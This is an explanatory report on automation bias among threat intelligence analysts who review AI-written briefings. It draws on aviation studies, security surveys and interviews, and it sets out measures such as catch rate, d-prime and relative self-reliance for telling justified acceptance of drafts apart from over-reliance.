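# Automation bias and the review of AI-written drafts by cyber threat intelligence analysts

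## What happens when an analyst reviews an AI draft, and what is automation bias?

Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is analysed information about attackers, their methods and their likely targets, which organisations use to decide how to defend themselves. Its main written product is the briefing, which gives decision-makers judgments and the evidence for them. In some teams, a language model now writes the first version, which an analyst then edits, accepts or rejects. An AI draft is a briefing, summary or report produced in this way. This process depends on the analyst noticing the model's errors, and a long line of research, most of it from outside security, examines why people in that position often miss them. The central term in this research is automation bias, the tendency to follow or trust an automated output instead of checking it oneself, and so to adopt its errors.

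No published study found so far logs the edits that threat intelligence analysts make to AI-written briefings. The closest measurements come from incident summaries and from the tickets of security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor an organisation's systems, investigate alerts and record the outcome. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a survey of 123 papers on AI for threat intelligence, found only 16 on generating and sharing intelligence. Far more dealt with collecting attack data or with using intelligence that others had shared.

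### One briefing, from request to release

Suppose that intruders have broken into two clinics, apparently through a remote-access gateway that a nearby hospital group also uses. The group's head of IT asks her CTI team whether to take the gateway offline this week to patch it or wait for the planned maintenance at the end of the month. (The hospitals, attackers and sources are invented.) Her question belongs to the planning and direction stage of the textbook cycle set out in *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023). Collection, analysis and dissemination follow, and readers' feedback shapes the next round.

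The analyst collects a government advisory on the gateway's flaw, the hospital group's own logs, and a public report by Corvane, a security firm, on the two break-ins. According to Corvane, the intruders used a loader, a small program that fetches further malware, which it had seen in earlier attacks by a group it calls Tin Lantern. Two pages later, Corvane adds that the loader has been on sale on a criminal forum since the spring. In an appendix, it mentions that the second clinic had already patched its gateway and that the intruders got in there with a stolen password. The forum sale weakens the link to Tin Lantern. The stolen password matters more to the head of IT because it means patching alone will not keep the intruders out.

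Real teams work in much this way. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft, describe the routine of a CTI division at a large technology company in *CyberThreat-Eval*. Analysts first triage incoming articles, then search for further evidence on the incidents they keep. They write while they search, revising the narrative when they find something valuable, and stop when new searches add nothing of substance. Analysts in the division told the researchers that one incident typically takes several hours. Microsoft's product page *Threat Intelligence Briefing Agent*, which is not a neutral source, gives a figure of hours to days for the collecting and filtering that come before any writing. In this routine, writing is part of the analysis, because an analyst who has to write the sentence about Tin Lantern has to decide how strong a claim Corvane's evidence supports.

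Even in manual work, analysts have always built on conclusions they could not fully inspect. *To Know What You Do Not Know* (van Gerwen, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual case, in which two analysts pass findings to a third, who has no good way to assess how uncertain the original sources were. The hospital analyst likewise never saw Corvane's forensic data.

She writes: "There is a roughly even chance that Tin Lantern carried out both intrusions. Our confidence in this judgment is low, because it rests on one firm's sighting of a tool that anyone can buy." She recommends patching this week and resetting passwords. A colleague edits the text and questions the reasoning, the team lead approves it, and the briefing goes out.

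Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), is the usual statement of what the people who sign such a document vouch for. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued it for the US intelligence agencies. It requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and to follow nine standards of tradecraft, the working rules of intelligence analysis. Four of the nine matter most for AI drafts: analysts should describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate reported information from assumptions and judgments, and weigh alternative explanations. The other five concern relevance to the reader, clear argument, changes from earlier judgments, accuracy and the use of visuals. The directive also sets a fixed scale for likelihood, on which "roughly even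 chance" means 45 to 55 per cent and "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. Confidence concerns the basis for a judgment, and analysts must not combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, which is why the hospital analyst wrote two. The directive binds only US agencies, which must also evaluate their products against it, but private teams borrow from it. Zeltser's *A Report Template for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, for example, takes its rules on calibrated confidence from the directive. Rubber-stamping means approving a draft without doing the checks that the approval is supposed to certify.

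### When a model writes the first version

Chen and colleagues also built a system, the Threat Research Agent, which their division has integrated into its workflow. A language model reads the starting article, generates search queries and retrieves material from the web and internal databases. A second component discards links that seem irrelevant, and a third assesses what remains. The model then drafts a report with citations, and the system checks technical details against outside references such as VirusTotal, a database of known malicious files. Finally, a human expert validates and corrects the draft and asks for more. By the time the analyst reviews the draft, the system has already chosen which sources to show her and drawn a conclusion.

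Suppose such a system answers the hospital's question with this draft: "We assess with high confidence that Tin Lantern carried out both intrusions and is likely to attack other hospital operators. Patching the gateway will close the route the attackers used." The draft cites Corvane's report, and the citation is genuine: the report does mention Tin Lantern. But the draft turns a sighting of a tool into an attribution and leaves out the forum sale and the stolen password. Its first sentence also mixes confidence with likelihood, which the directive forbids.

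An analyst reviewing an AI draft asks "is anything wrong with this?" instead of "who did this?" The likely effect is what psychologists call anchoring, in which the first piece of information a person receives gets disproportionate weight in the final judgment. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured anchoring in 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI's estimate influenced the experts' second answers nearly as much as their own earlier estimates did. Some movement toward good advice is sensible, and estimating a percentage from an image is very different from reviewing a paragraph about an attacker. But the experiment does show that specialist training does not remove anchoring. The pathologists had also made an independent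 judgment beforehand, which the reviewer of an AI draft usually has not.

The trade publication SC Media describes the difficulty in terms of Directive 203. When a person wrote the judgment, an editor could ask her which source supported it and what other explanation she had considered. A generated text has the same register and the same phrases of measured confidence, but it has no author who weighed the evidence and can answer those questions. A list of sources at the end does not solve this, because it does not show which source supports which judgment. Attaching citations to individual claims, as SC Media recommends, helps but is not enough. The Tin Lantern sentence, for example, has a citation that does not support it. The time and effort needed to establish whether a statement in a draft is true is called the verification cost. Here the analyst must read Corvane's report through to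 the appendix to find the error, whereas reading the draft's sentence takes a few seconds.

There is some evidence that AI drafts are better written than sourced. Chen and colleagues scored model-written profiles of attackers on a five-point scale, using a second model as judge after calibrating it against human experts. Profiles from OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 4.75 for clarity, 3.66 for accuracy and 2.97 for attribution to sources. In one error they show, a model mistook the identifier of a software change for the fingerprint of a malicious file, which could misdirect an investigation. The models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The gap between clarity and sourcing still matters because hurried readers notice clarity first.

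### Errors of commission and omission

Researchers divide the errors that automation bias produces into two kinds, and the hospital draft could lead to both. An error of commission happens when a person acts on wrong output without verifying it, or in spite of contrary information. For example, the analyst opens the citation, sees the name Tin Lantern, and approves the sentence, even though another group had bought the loader and carried out the attacks. An error of omission happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. For example, the analyst releases the briefing with no mention of the stolen password, the head of IT patches the gateway, and the intruders use the password to log in a week later.

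Both definitions come from work on alarms and monitoring aids, where omission meant that the machine did not report an event. Applying the word to a fact missing from a text is a natural extension. An omission is probably harder for the reviewer to catch than a false attribution, because the draft contains no sentence for her to test. She will find the missing password only if she reads the source beyond what she needs to check the draft's claims.

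The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount sound advice because it comes from a machine. If the model had reported the forum sale correctly, an analyst who believes that models make things up might have deleted it without reading it. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, places aversion and automation bias at opposite ends of a spectrum and regards automation bias as often the more dangerous. The spectrum is a little too neat, because an analyst can make both errors in one draft, for instance by keeping the confident attribution and deleting the caveat. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising the older literature, says this requires trust that matches the aid's actual reliability.

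None of this is visible in a finished briefing, so researchers have to measure it in other ways. One is the seeded error, a known mistake that they place in a draft to see whether reviewers catch it. Another is draft reuse, the share of an AI draft's text that remains in the document the analyst files. High reuse alone is ambiguous because an analyst may be right to keep most of a good draft, so researchers need further measures to distinguish justified acceptance from bias. Deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse, shows up only over months or years. For an analyst whose first job is reviewing AI drafts, the more pressing worry may be never acquiring the skill in the first place.

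### From the cockpit to the language model

The concept comes from aviation psychology. In the 1990s Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked whether cockpit computer aids, introduced to reduce human error, might cause new kinds of error. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the main experiment. Eighty students flew a simple simulator in which they tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and on six other occasions it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted.

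Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They estimated the aid's reliability at about 82 per cent when it was 94, so ignorance of its faults does not explain these errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

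The abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) states that unaided participants outperformed those with the aid. That holds for the events on which the aid gave no prompt, but over all 100 events the aided group did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. An aid can therefore improve average performance and still produce errors that people working alone would hardly ever make. Both effects matter when a CTI team decides whether to use AI drafts.

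In a second study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots rather than students, using airline-style cockpits with computer displays. Imposing accountability on the pilots made no significant difference to their performance, but those who reported feeling accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, which is a reason to be wary of an analyst's sincere recollection that she checked the source.

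Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on automation bias in 2010. Drawing on that review, Rosbach and colleagues describe automation bias as treating automated suggestions as infallible and trusting them blindly instead of actively searching for information. Alberdi et al. (2009) objected to the word "over-reliance" because it presumes a cause, which can lead organisations to respond with training or new procedures when other mechanisms may be at work. This objection has force for AI drafts, since an analyst who misses the stolen password may trust the model too much, or she may not have had the hour she needed to read the appendix.

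*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It reports that evidence of this bias in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. The report's main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting them took extra effort, and when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI.

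How far these findings apply to threat briefings is a matter of judgment. The students also had to operate a joystick, and much of the human-factors research links automation bias to doing several tasks at once, whereas an analyst may be able to give a draft her full attention. However, Rosbach and colleagues note that researchers have also found the bias in single-task settings, possibly because the output was hard to verify. Verification is harder for the analyst than it was for the students, because they could glance at gauges that were always correct, while her sources take a long time to read and may be wrong.

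## How many threat intelligence teams use AI to write, and how far do they say they trust it?

Surveys of security staff suggest that somewhat under half of CTI teams use AI, and that perhaps a quarter use it to summarise material or write reports. In one survey, 86 per cent of respondents said they trust what AI produces, but in another, two-thirds said that AI guidance had misled their team at least once in a year. All of this evidence is self-reported, and none of it shows what analysts check before they approve a draft.

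### Who uses AI, and for what

The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, surveys cyber threat intelligence (CTI) staff every year. Its latest survey, run between November 2025 and January 2026, covered 401 security professionals, and 67 heads of security answered separate questions. SANS's *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) reports that 45 per cent of organisations use AI in their CTI programmes, chiefly to summarise data and write reports. Another 32 per cent plan to adopt it, according to *6 Key Findings from the SANS CTI Survey* (2026), a summary by Flare, one of the survey's sponsors. Flare gives figures of 56 per cent for summarising and report writing, 46 per cent for extracting information from raw data and 45 per cent for automating workflows.

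Neither organisation states what the 56 per cent is a percentage of. It cannot be the share of all organisations that already use AI this way, since only 45 per cent use AI at all. If it is a share of current users, about 25 per cent of organisations use AI to summarise or write. If organisations that plan to adopt AI also answered the question, the figure is about 43 per cent, but that includes teams that have not started using AI.

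The category also combines summarizing sources with writing reports, and the analyst's job differs between the two. If the hospital analyst has a model condense thirty articles for her to read, she still has to write the sentence about Tin Lantern and decide how strong to make it. If the model writes the report, she reviews the model's sentence. Only the second case involves an AI draft of the briefing, so the share of teams that review such drafts may well be lower than a quarter.

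A year earlier, the figure for AI use of any kind was lower. *SANS 2025 CTI Survey* (Brown and Sfakianakis, 2025) reported that "more than a third" of organisations used AI somewhere in their CTI programme, but gave no exact figure. It had 489 responses, including 101 from CTI analysts and 93 from threat researchers. Use has probably grown since then, but by how much is uncertain. Even a random sample of 401 people would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, and people who choose to answer a survey are not a random sample.

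The main use may have changed as well. SANS Institute's *SANS 2025 CTI Survey Webcast & Forum* (2025) lists data collection and analysis scoring as the most common uses that year and does not mention writing. Brown and Sfakianakis also asked how valuable AI was, or would be, at each stage of the intelligence cycle. About 25 per cent of respondents rated its value as high for analysis, against 11 per cent for dissemination, when intelligence reaches its readers. The lower figure is hard to read as a judgement on AI-written reports, because the dissemination option described tailoring detection to each consumer, summarising came under analysis, and no option described drafting a briefing.

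One respondent to the 2025 survey gave the example of a financial institution that had used automation and AI tools to cut the delivery time of its intelligence summaries by 60 per cent. The example does not cover errors or how much of the time saved came from less checking. Eighty per cent of teams deliver intelligence in written reports, so many others could try the same thing.

SANS Institute adds that the "human-in-the-loop model" is holding firm, meaning that a person still handles the AI's output before it takes effect, but it does not describe what that person does. Most formal CTI teams have fewer than four full-time staff, which limits how they can review drafts. According to Flare, nearly a quarter of organisations rely on a single person or on people who also have other duties. The hospital briefing passed from the analyst to a colleague and then to the team lead, but in a team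 of one, the person who prompts the model may also be the only reviewer of its output.

SOCs report wider but looser use of AI. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) drew on 444 practitioners, the largest group of whom were SOC analysts, and on 69 executives who answered a parallel survey. It found that 79 per cent of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools, while 36 per cent have built them into a defined workflow. The 79 per cent figure is a poor guide to AI writing, since "machine learning" includes detection software that flags suspicious activity and writes nothing. SANS also does not say whether the AI figures describe all 444 practitioners, who completed the main questions, or only the roughly 150 who went on to a second part on metrics and threat intelligence.

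Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), a security vendor's commentary on these results, claims that analysts who use AI outside a workflow end up with "confident, well-formatted outputs that go unchallenged". That may be right, and it describes the risk in the Tin Lantern draft well. But the lack of a defined workflow doesn't show that nobody challenged the output, since analysts can check a draft carefully without a procedure. They can also approve a draft carelessly while following one.

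*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) gives a closer measure of writing, though it covers security work in general. Its 536 respondents were security and IT staff at organisations that already used AI or planned to. Forty per cent said their teams use generative AI to write incident reports, 56 per cent to analyse logs and 51 per cent to explain threats. An incident report resembles a briefing in form, but its writer usually describes events in her own organisation's systems and can check them against its logs. The hospital analyst, by contrast, had to rely on a report from Corvane, whose data she could not see.

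In Bromiley's survey, 41 per cent of organisations used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, and 39 per cent used it informally with no policy. Informal use is a problem for review because a team lead who does not know that a model wrote a paragraph has no reason to read it differently from a colleague's.

Fewer organisations use AI systems that do more than draft. Flashpoint, a threat intelligence vendor, asked about agentic AI in a 2026 survey of threat intelligence programmes. Agentic AI is software that carries out a chain of steps by itself, such as searching for sources and then writing from them. In the survey, 25 per cent of organisations used it in production for threat intelligence, 20 per cent were piloting it and 35 per cent planned to adopt it within one to two years (IT-Online, 2026). Flashpoint describes the 75 per cent without a production system as "still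 evaluating". This overstates their interest, because about 20 per cent of all organisations were neither using nor piloting it and had no plan to adopt it in that period. IT-Online gives no sample size, so the figures are a rough indication at best.

### The 86 per cent who trust AI output

The highest trust figure comes from a survey by Recorded Future, a company that sells threat intelligence and AI tools for working with it. According to its report *The State of AI + Automation in Threat Intelligence* (2025), the company ran the survey with UserEvidence, which it calls a "vendor-neutral customer voice platform", and more than 520 people answered.

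Recorded Future has worded the main result in two ways. *New Report Sheds Light on the State of AI and Automation* states that 86 per cent "expressed high trust in AI-generated outputs", while *Beyond the Hype* states that the same 86 per cent "trust AI-generated output". A respondent who trusts AI a little would fit the second description but not the first. Neither page gives the question or the possible answers. The company also describes the respondents inconsistently, as "security leaders" in one place and as "security executives and analysts" in another.

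It is unclear which outputs people had in mind when they said how far they trusted AI. According to Recorded Future's survey, the most common uses were summarising reports, scoring threats and recommending actions. A person can reasonably trust a model to shorten an article but not to identify who carried out an attack. Recorded Future also reports that not all teams are ready to hand critical decisions to AI, which suggests that their trust has limits of this kind.

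Another result suggests that some of the trust was general goodwill. Nearly 75 per cent of organisations had moved past pilots into active use, but 86 per cent of respondents expressed trust. If both percentages have the same base, at least one respondent in ten trusted AI output but worked for an organisation that was not yet actively using it.

Recorded Future's 75 per cent is also about twice the "more than a third" that SANS found in the same year. Part of the gap probably arises because Recorded Future counted "AI and automation" together, and many CTI teams automated their data feeds long before language models existed. Organisation size may explain some of the rest. The smallest organisations Recorded Future mentions have 1,000 to 5,000 employees, whereas nearly half of SANS respondents worked in organisations with no more than 1,000.

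When Bromiley asked respondents where they were confident in AI decisions made without human involvement, 49 per cent chose classifying threats, 40 per cent chose ranking vulnerabilities by urgency, and only 30 per cent chose confirming that a threat is real. Confidence was highest for sorting things into known categories and lower for tasks where the answer depends on context. Attribution, as in the Tin Lantern sentence, seems closer to the second kind of task, though it was not one of the options.

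About two-thirds of the same people said an AI security tool had given guidance that "led your team in the wrong direction" at least once in the past 12 months. Asked to estimate how often this had happened, 32 per cent answered never, 23 per cent one to five times, 20 per cent six to ten times, 13 per cent 11 to 20 times, and 9 per cent more than 20 times. The two-thirds figure probably describes organisations that already use AI, because only 1 per cent chose the answer "I don't use AI", while 22 per cent of organisations in the survey were not actively using it in their security strategy.

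These counts are not error rates, because they don't account for how much each tool was used. Ten bad leads in a year would be few for a tool that answered 20,000 questions but many for one that answered 40. "Guidance" also covers far more than text, including wrong leads in an investigation and false alarms. Still, the result makes it unlikely that security staff think AI is always right. One respondent described treating it as a "digital intern" whose work the team checks.

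### What practitioners say when researchers ask for detail

Interviews can show what people mean by trust. The fullest study so far is *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), for which Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people from the security operations centres (SOCs) of 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Seven were analysts, nine were security engineers, three tested defences by simulating attacks, and six were managers or heads of security. All had used language models.

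In sessions averaging 79 minutes, participants listed possible uses of language models and placed each on a grid by likely impact and feasibility. They then drew an ideal workflow, argued against it, and finally rated five risks that the researchers had chosen in advance. The researchers recorded whether each statement came from practice or expectation, which the large surveys mostly do not separate clearly.

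Almost all participants found language models helpful for summarising threat intelligence, and they rated report writing as a use with high impact and high feasibility. One engineer, whose SOC was testing AI-written text for its reports at the time of the interview, doubted that the quality would satisfy customers, but later told the researchers that the system had gone into production. But most participants rejected leaving the decision to a model when detecting attacks and analysing incidents.

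Relying on this line between writing and deciding is risky in a CTI team, because the text contains the decision. When a model writes that Tin Lantern "carried out both intrusions", it has made an attribution. A SOC that automates its reports may already have an analyst's verdict for the model to put into words, but a CTI team that automates its briefings may not. None of the 25 participants had the job title of threat intelligence analyst, so the study offers no direct evidence on how people in that role see the difference.

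In almost all the interviews, participants rated over-reliance as the highest risk, above hallucination (false information that a model invents). They most feared that an analyst would believe a wrong answer and let an attack through. The researchers had included over-reliance in the list of risks they showed participants, which may have made it more prominent, but participants had also voiced concerns freely before they saw the list.

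A few participants admitted that they do not always verify a model's output. Asked for causes, participants blamed a lack of expertise, habit, growing trust, time pressure, exhaustion and the persuasive form of the output. They also said that analysts feel less accountable when they share a decision with a machine. This matches the flight simulator experiment, in which students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility made more errors. One SOC manager predicted a gradual change but did not report having seen one. In this prediction, people skip a review once because the tool has worked well, then skip it again, until nobody notices that the model is making the decisions.

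Most participants named human checking as the remedy, and some said it was already being done. One engineer said experienced colleagues read the model's output and cross-check it by hand. Other safeguards were mostly proposals. Nearly everyone recommended having the model retrieve relevant documents before it answers, but only one participant reported using such a system. Many wanted the model to give reasons and sources. Two others doubted how much that would help, because a model can argue well for a wrong conclusion and citations can be unreliable. The Tin Lantern draft, for example, cites a real source that does not support the claim.

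In a second study, *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 posts about language models from security forums on Reddit, the earliest from December 2022. They found that practitioners mostly use these tools on their own initiative, to save time on low-risk work. Practitioners reported real gains but gave the tools little independence, because they doubted their reliability and checking the output took effort. People posting under pseudonyms have less reason than interviewees to make their employers look careful, but researchers can rarely confirm who they are, and people with strong opinions are more likely to post.

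In both studies, practitioners wanted to check AI output but found that checking took a lot of effort. These findings are more compatible with the 86 per cent figure than they first appear, because someone who finds a tool useful and checks its output only when the stakes seem high could truthfully say in a survey that she trusts it.

### Managers, sponsors and unnoticed errors

Some people who answer surveys about AI do not do the work themselves. Exabeam, a security software company, commissioned a survey of 1,000 security professionals that separated executives from analysts. Digitalisation World's *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners* (2025) reports that 71 per cent of executives believed AI had significantly improved productivity, compared with 22 per cent of analysts. ITPro's *Executives think AI can supercharge cybersecurity teams* adds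 that 38 per cent of executives would let AI complete tasks independently, compared with 10 per cent of analysts, and that people who used the tools daily had less confidence in them. In interviews by Thurner and colleagues, managers similarly stressed the value of automation, while analysts stressed the need for manual checks.

Managers and staff may disagree about which rules exist. In Bromiley's survey, 50 per cent of security leaders said that their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, but only 36 per cent of practitioners did. Bromiley treats this as a real difference in perception because both groups answered the same question, but with only 57 leaders, chance could account for much of the gap. The problem affects the 2025 CTI survey less, since only 42 of its 489 respondents were security managers or directors. It might affect Recorded Future's survey more, but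 the company does not say how many of its 520 respondents held such roles.

Recorded Future, Flashpoint and Exabeam have a commercial interest in their published results because they sell in the market those results describe. Seven security companies sponsored the 2026 CTI survey, and SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors for the AI survey, including Google and Microsoft. SANS also has an interest, since it sells training and recommends in its AI report that employers invest in their staff's skills. These interests don't prove that anyone altered a result, but they are a reason to give more weight to findings that are awkward for the sponsors, such as the finding that AI guidance had misled two-thirds of respondents, and less to a trust figure that a vendor published without the survey question.

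Even with better samples and neutral sponsors, surveys would miss the errors that respondents never noticed. Suppose that two teams each follow wrong AI advice ten times in a year. The first reviews its work afterwards, finds eight of the errors and answers "six to ten times". The second does no such review and answers "never", so it would seem from the survey to have the better tool, even though both teams were misled equally often.

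The hospital's CTI team could easily end up in the second group. If the head of IT patches the gateway and the intruders return with the stolen password, the team can count this as an AI error only after someone traces the break-in to a fact missing from a briefing. Many organisations have no routine for this. SANS Institute found that 49 per cent of CTI programmes do not gather systematic feedback on their effectiveness. In Bromiley's survey, only 25 per cent of respondents tracked recall, the share of real threats that the AI catches, and without that figure a team has little idea what its AI left out.

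Claims about checking have a similar weakness. The security vendor Swimlane found that 92 per cent of respondents were confident of spotting a bad AI recommendation, but people who miss one don't know that they missed it. Thurner and colleagues warn that their participants may have overstated how thoroughly they validate a model's output or kept quiet about unauthorised use. One head of security did tell them about such use, saying that employees had sent work data to private email accounts so they could enter it into ChatGPT. Respondents may also be honestly mistaken, like the pilots who remembered cockpit cues that had never appeared.

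Stated trust can also be a poor guide to behaviour. The students in Skitka's flight simulator study underestimated their aid's reliability and would have seemed sceptical in a survey, yet they followed most of its wrong directives.

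## How can justified acceptance be told apart from automation bias?

Stated trust is a poor guide to behaviour, so researchers have to watch what analysts do with AI drafts. The acceptance rate is the easiest thing to measure, but a high rate can't by itself distinguish justified acceptance from automation bias, because analysts should accept good drafts. If 98 of a model's 100 drafts are sound, a perfect reviewer accepts 98 and a reviewer who approves them all unread accepts 100. Researchers need drafts whose errors they already know to tell these two reviewers apart. They also need to know how analysts perform without the AI to show that it caused the errors that got through.

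It can even be rational to favour an automated aid's answers. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) models a person who sorts items into two classes with the help of an automated system. In that model, the person does best by requiring less evidence for an answer the system supports than for one it contradicts. A second model, in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), implies that taking more advice improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can make them worse when the person is more accurate. Briefings are more complicated than either model because a language model may be better than the analyst at condensing a government advisory but worse at attribution. The analyst may therefore be right to accept one sentence of a draft more readily than another.

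Two common measures in experiments share the weakness of the acceptance rate. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives their formulas:

agreement fraction = decisions that match the AI's ÷ all decisions

switch fraction = decisions changed to match the AI's ÷ decisions that at first differed from the AI's

The switch fraction at least excludes cases in which the person agreed with the AI from the start. But neither formula accounts for whether the AI was right, so *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, concludes that neither can show appropriate reliance.

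### What a valid test needs

*Bias in the Loop* (2025), the original report of the data-labelling experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, describes one way to obtain known errors. Participants recruited online extracted greenhouse gas figures from tables in company reports. Experts had already established the correct figures. The researchers prepared suggestions by hand, presented them as AI-generated, and included four kinds of error that language models had often made in earlier work.

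Judgments about a threat report are harder to score than entries in a table of emissions, where each cell has one correct figure, because the hospital's analyst may never learn whether Tin Lantern broke into the clinics. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors about what the evidence shows. For example, anyone who reads Corvane's report to the end can confirm that it does not justify "high confidence" and that the second clinic had already patched its gateway. Before the test begins, experts should agree on each flaw and on which drafts are sound. Otherwise, an analyst who rejects a draft because of a defect the experimenters missed will be marked wrong. A manager can plant errors in everyday work too, but a test for bias also needs a comparison group.

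One comparison group answers the same requests from the same sources without a draft, which shows how the draft affects the finished briefing. In Skitka's flight simulator study, the aided students' failure to notice unannounced events points to bias only because unaided students noticed nearly all of them. Another group reviews the same drafts but believes that a colleague wrote them, which shows whether analysts review a draft differently when they think a machine wrote it. Experimenters should assign people to groups at random, since analysts who volunteer to work with AI may differ from those who don't.

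The participants should also be analysts. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or online workers, who might miss an error about malware simply because they know too little about it.

### Two analysts who each accept 90 drafts

Suppose that two analysts review the same 100 drafts, of which 20 are flawed and 80 are sound. (The analysts and all their results are invented.) Each accepts 90. Three measures separate them:

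catch rate = flawed drafts rejected ÷ all flawed drafts

false rejection rate = sound drafts rejected ÷ all sound drafts

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts accepted | 90 | 90 |
| Sound drafts accepted, of 80 | 76 | 78 |
| Flawed drafts accepted, of 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Catch rate | 6 ÷ 20 = 30% | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% |
| False rejection rate | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% | 2 ÷ 80 = 2.5% |
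| Sensitivity, d′ | about 1.12 | about 1.71 |

The third measure, called sensitivity or d′ ("d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory, a framework for studying how well people pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The theory assumes that every draft arouses some suspicion in the reviewer and that flawed drafts arouse more on average. In the basic version, set out in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), suspicion follows a normal curve of the same width for both kinds of draft, and d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of zero cannot tell flawed drafts from sound ones.

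The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve. It gives 0 for 50 per cent, −0.52 for 30 per cent and −1.64 for 5 per cent, so A's d′ is −0.52 − (−1.64), or about 1.12. For B, the same calculation gives −0.25 − (−1.96), or about 1.71.

The same two rates also give the criterion, the amount of suspicion at which the reviewer rejects a draft:

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

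A's criterion is 1.08 and B's is 1.11. Positive values mean reluctance to reject, so the two are about equally reluctant, and B does better because she sees the difference between good and bad drafts more clearly. (In *Beyond AI advice* the sign is reversed, because there the "signal" is correct advice and a negative value means readiness to accept.)

Researchers need both numbers because an analyst can catch more errors simply by becoming more suspicious. If, after a warning about AI mistakes, A catches 12 of the 20 flawed drafts but also rejects 15 sound ones, her catch rate has doubled but her d′ is still about 1.1. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studied language models as reviewers, separates the two numbers because a change in accuracy could come from either one. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues similarly against relying on accuracy and agreement rates in studies of people.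 Accuracy is especially uninformative when most drafts are sound. Without the warning, A makes 82 correct decisions and B makes 86, but someone who approved all 100 drafts unread would make 80.

Twenty flawed drafts are too few to rank A and B with confidence, since chance could easily account for a difference of two catches. Small samples can also make d′ infinite. If an analyst rejects no sound drafts, her false rejection rate is zero, and z of zero is minus infinity. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, uses a common correction, adding 0.5 to each count of responses and 1 to each total. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) instead replaces a rate of zero with 0.5 ÷ n, where n is the number of trials. But with 20 flawed and 80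 sound drafts, an analyst who approves everything gets a d′ of about 0.5 under either correction. Researchers who use one should therefore compare analysts' scores with that figure as well as with zero.

### Was analyst A biased?

A's acceptance of 14 flawed drafts does not by itself show automation bias, because she might have made the same errors without them. To check, equally experienced analysts could answer the same 20 requests without a draft. If 14 of their briefings contain the same errors, the sources are probably misleading, and A would have released about as many errors working alone. If only two do, the AI drafts probably led A into about 12 errors that she would otherwise have avoided.

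The group with the human label helps to explain those 12. If analysts who think a colleague wrote the drafts also catch 30 per cent of the flawed ones, A may have trouble reviewing other people's text, or too little time to do it, and a warning about AI would do little to help.

An unaided group provides an average, which cannot show how a draft affected any one of A's decisions. To measure that effect, researchers have to record what she thought before she saw the draft. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) bases two measures on this idea. A person decides alone, then sees the AI's advice and decides again.

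relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person kept a right answer against the AI's wrong one ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Low relative self-reliance suggests automation bias, while low relative AI reliance suggests algorithm aversion or stubbornness. Both measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed at the start. If A had already blamed Tin Lantern before she read the draft, her acceptance of that sentence would be left out. An older measure, which Raees and Papangelis found in about as many experiments, counts every accepted error as over-reliance, so it would include all 14 of hers.

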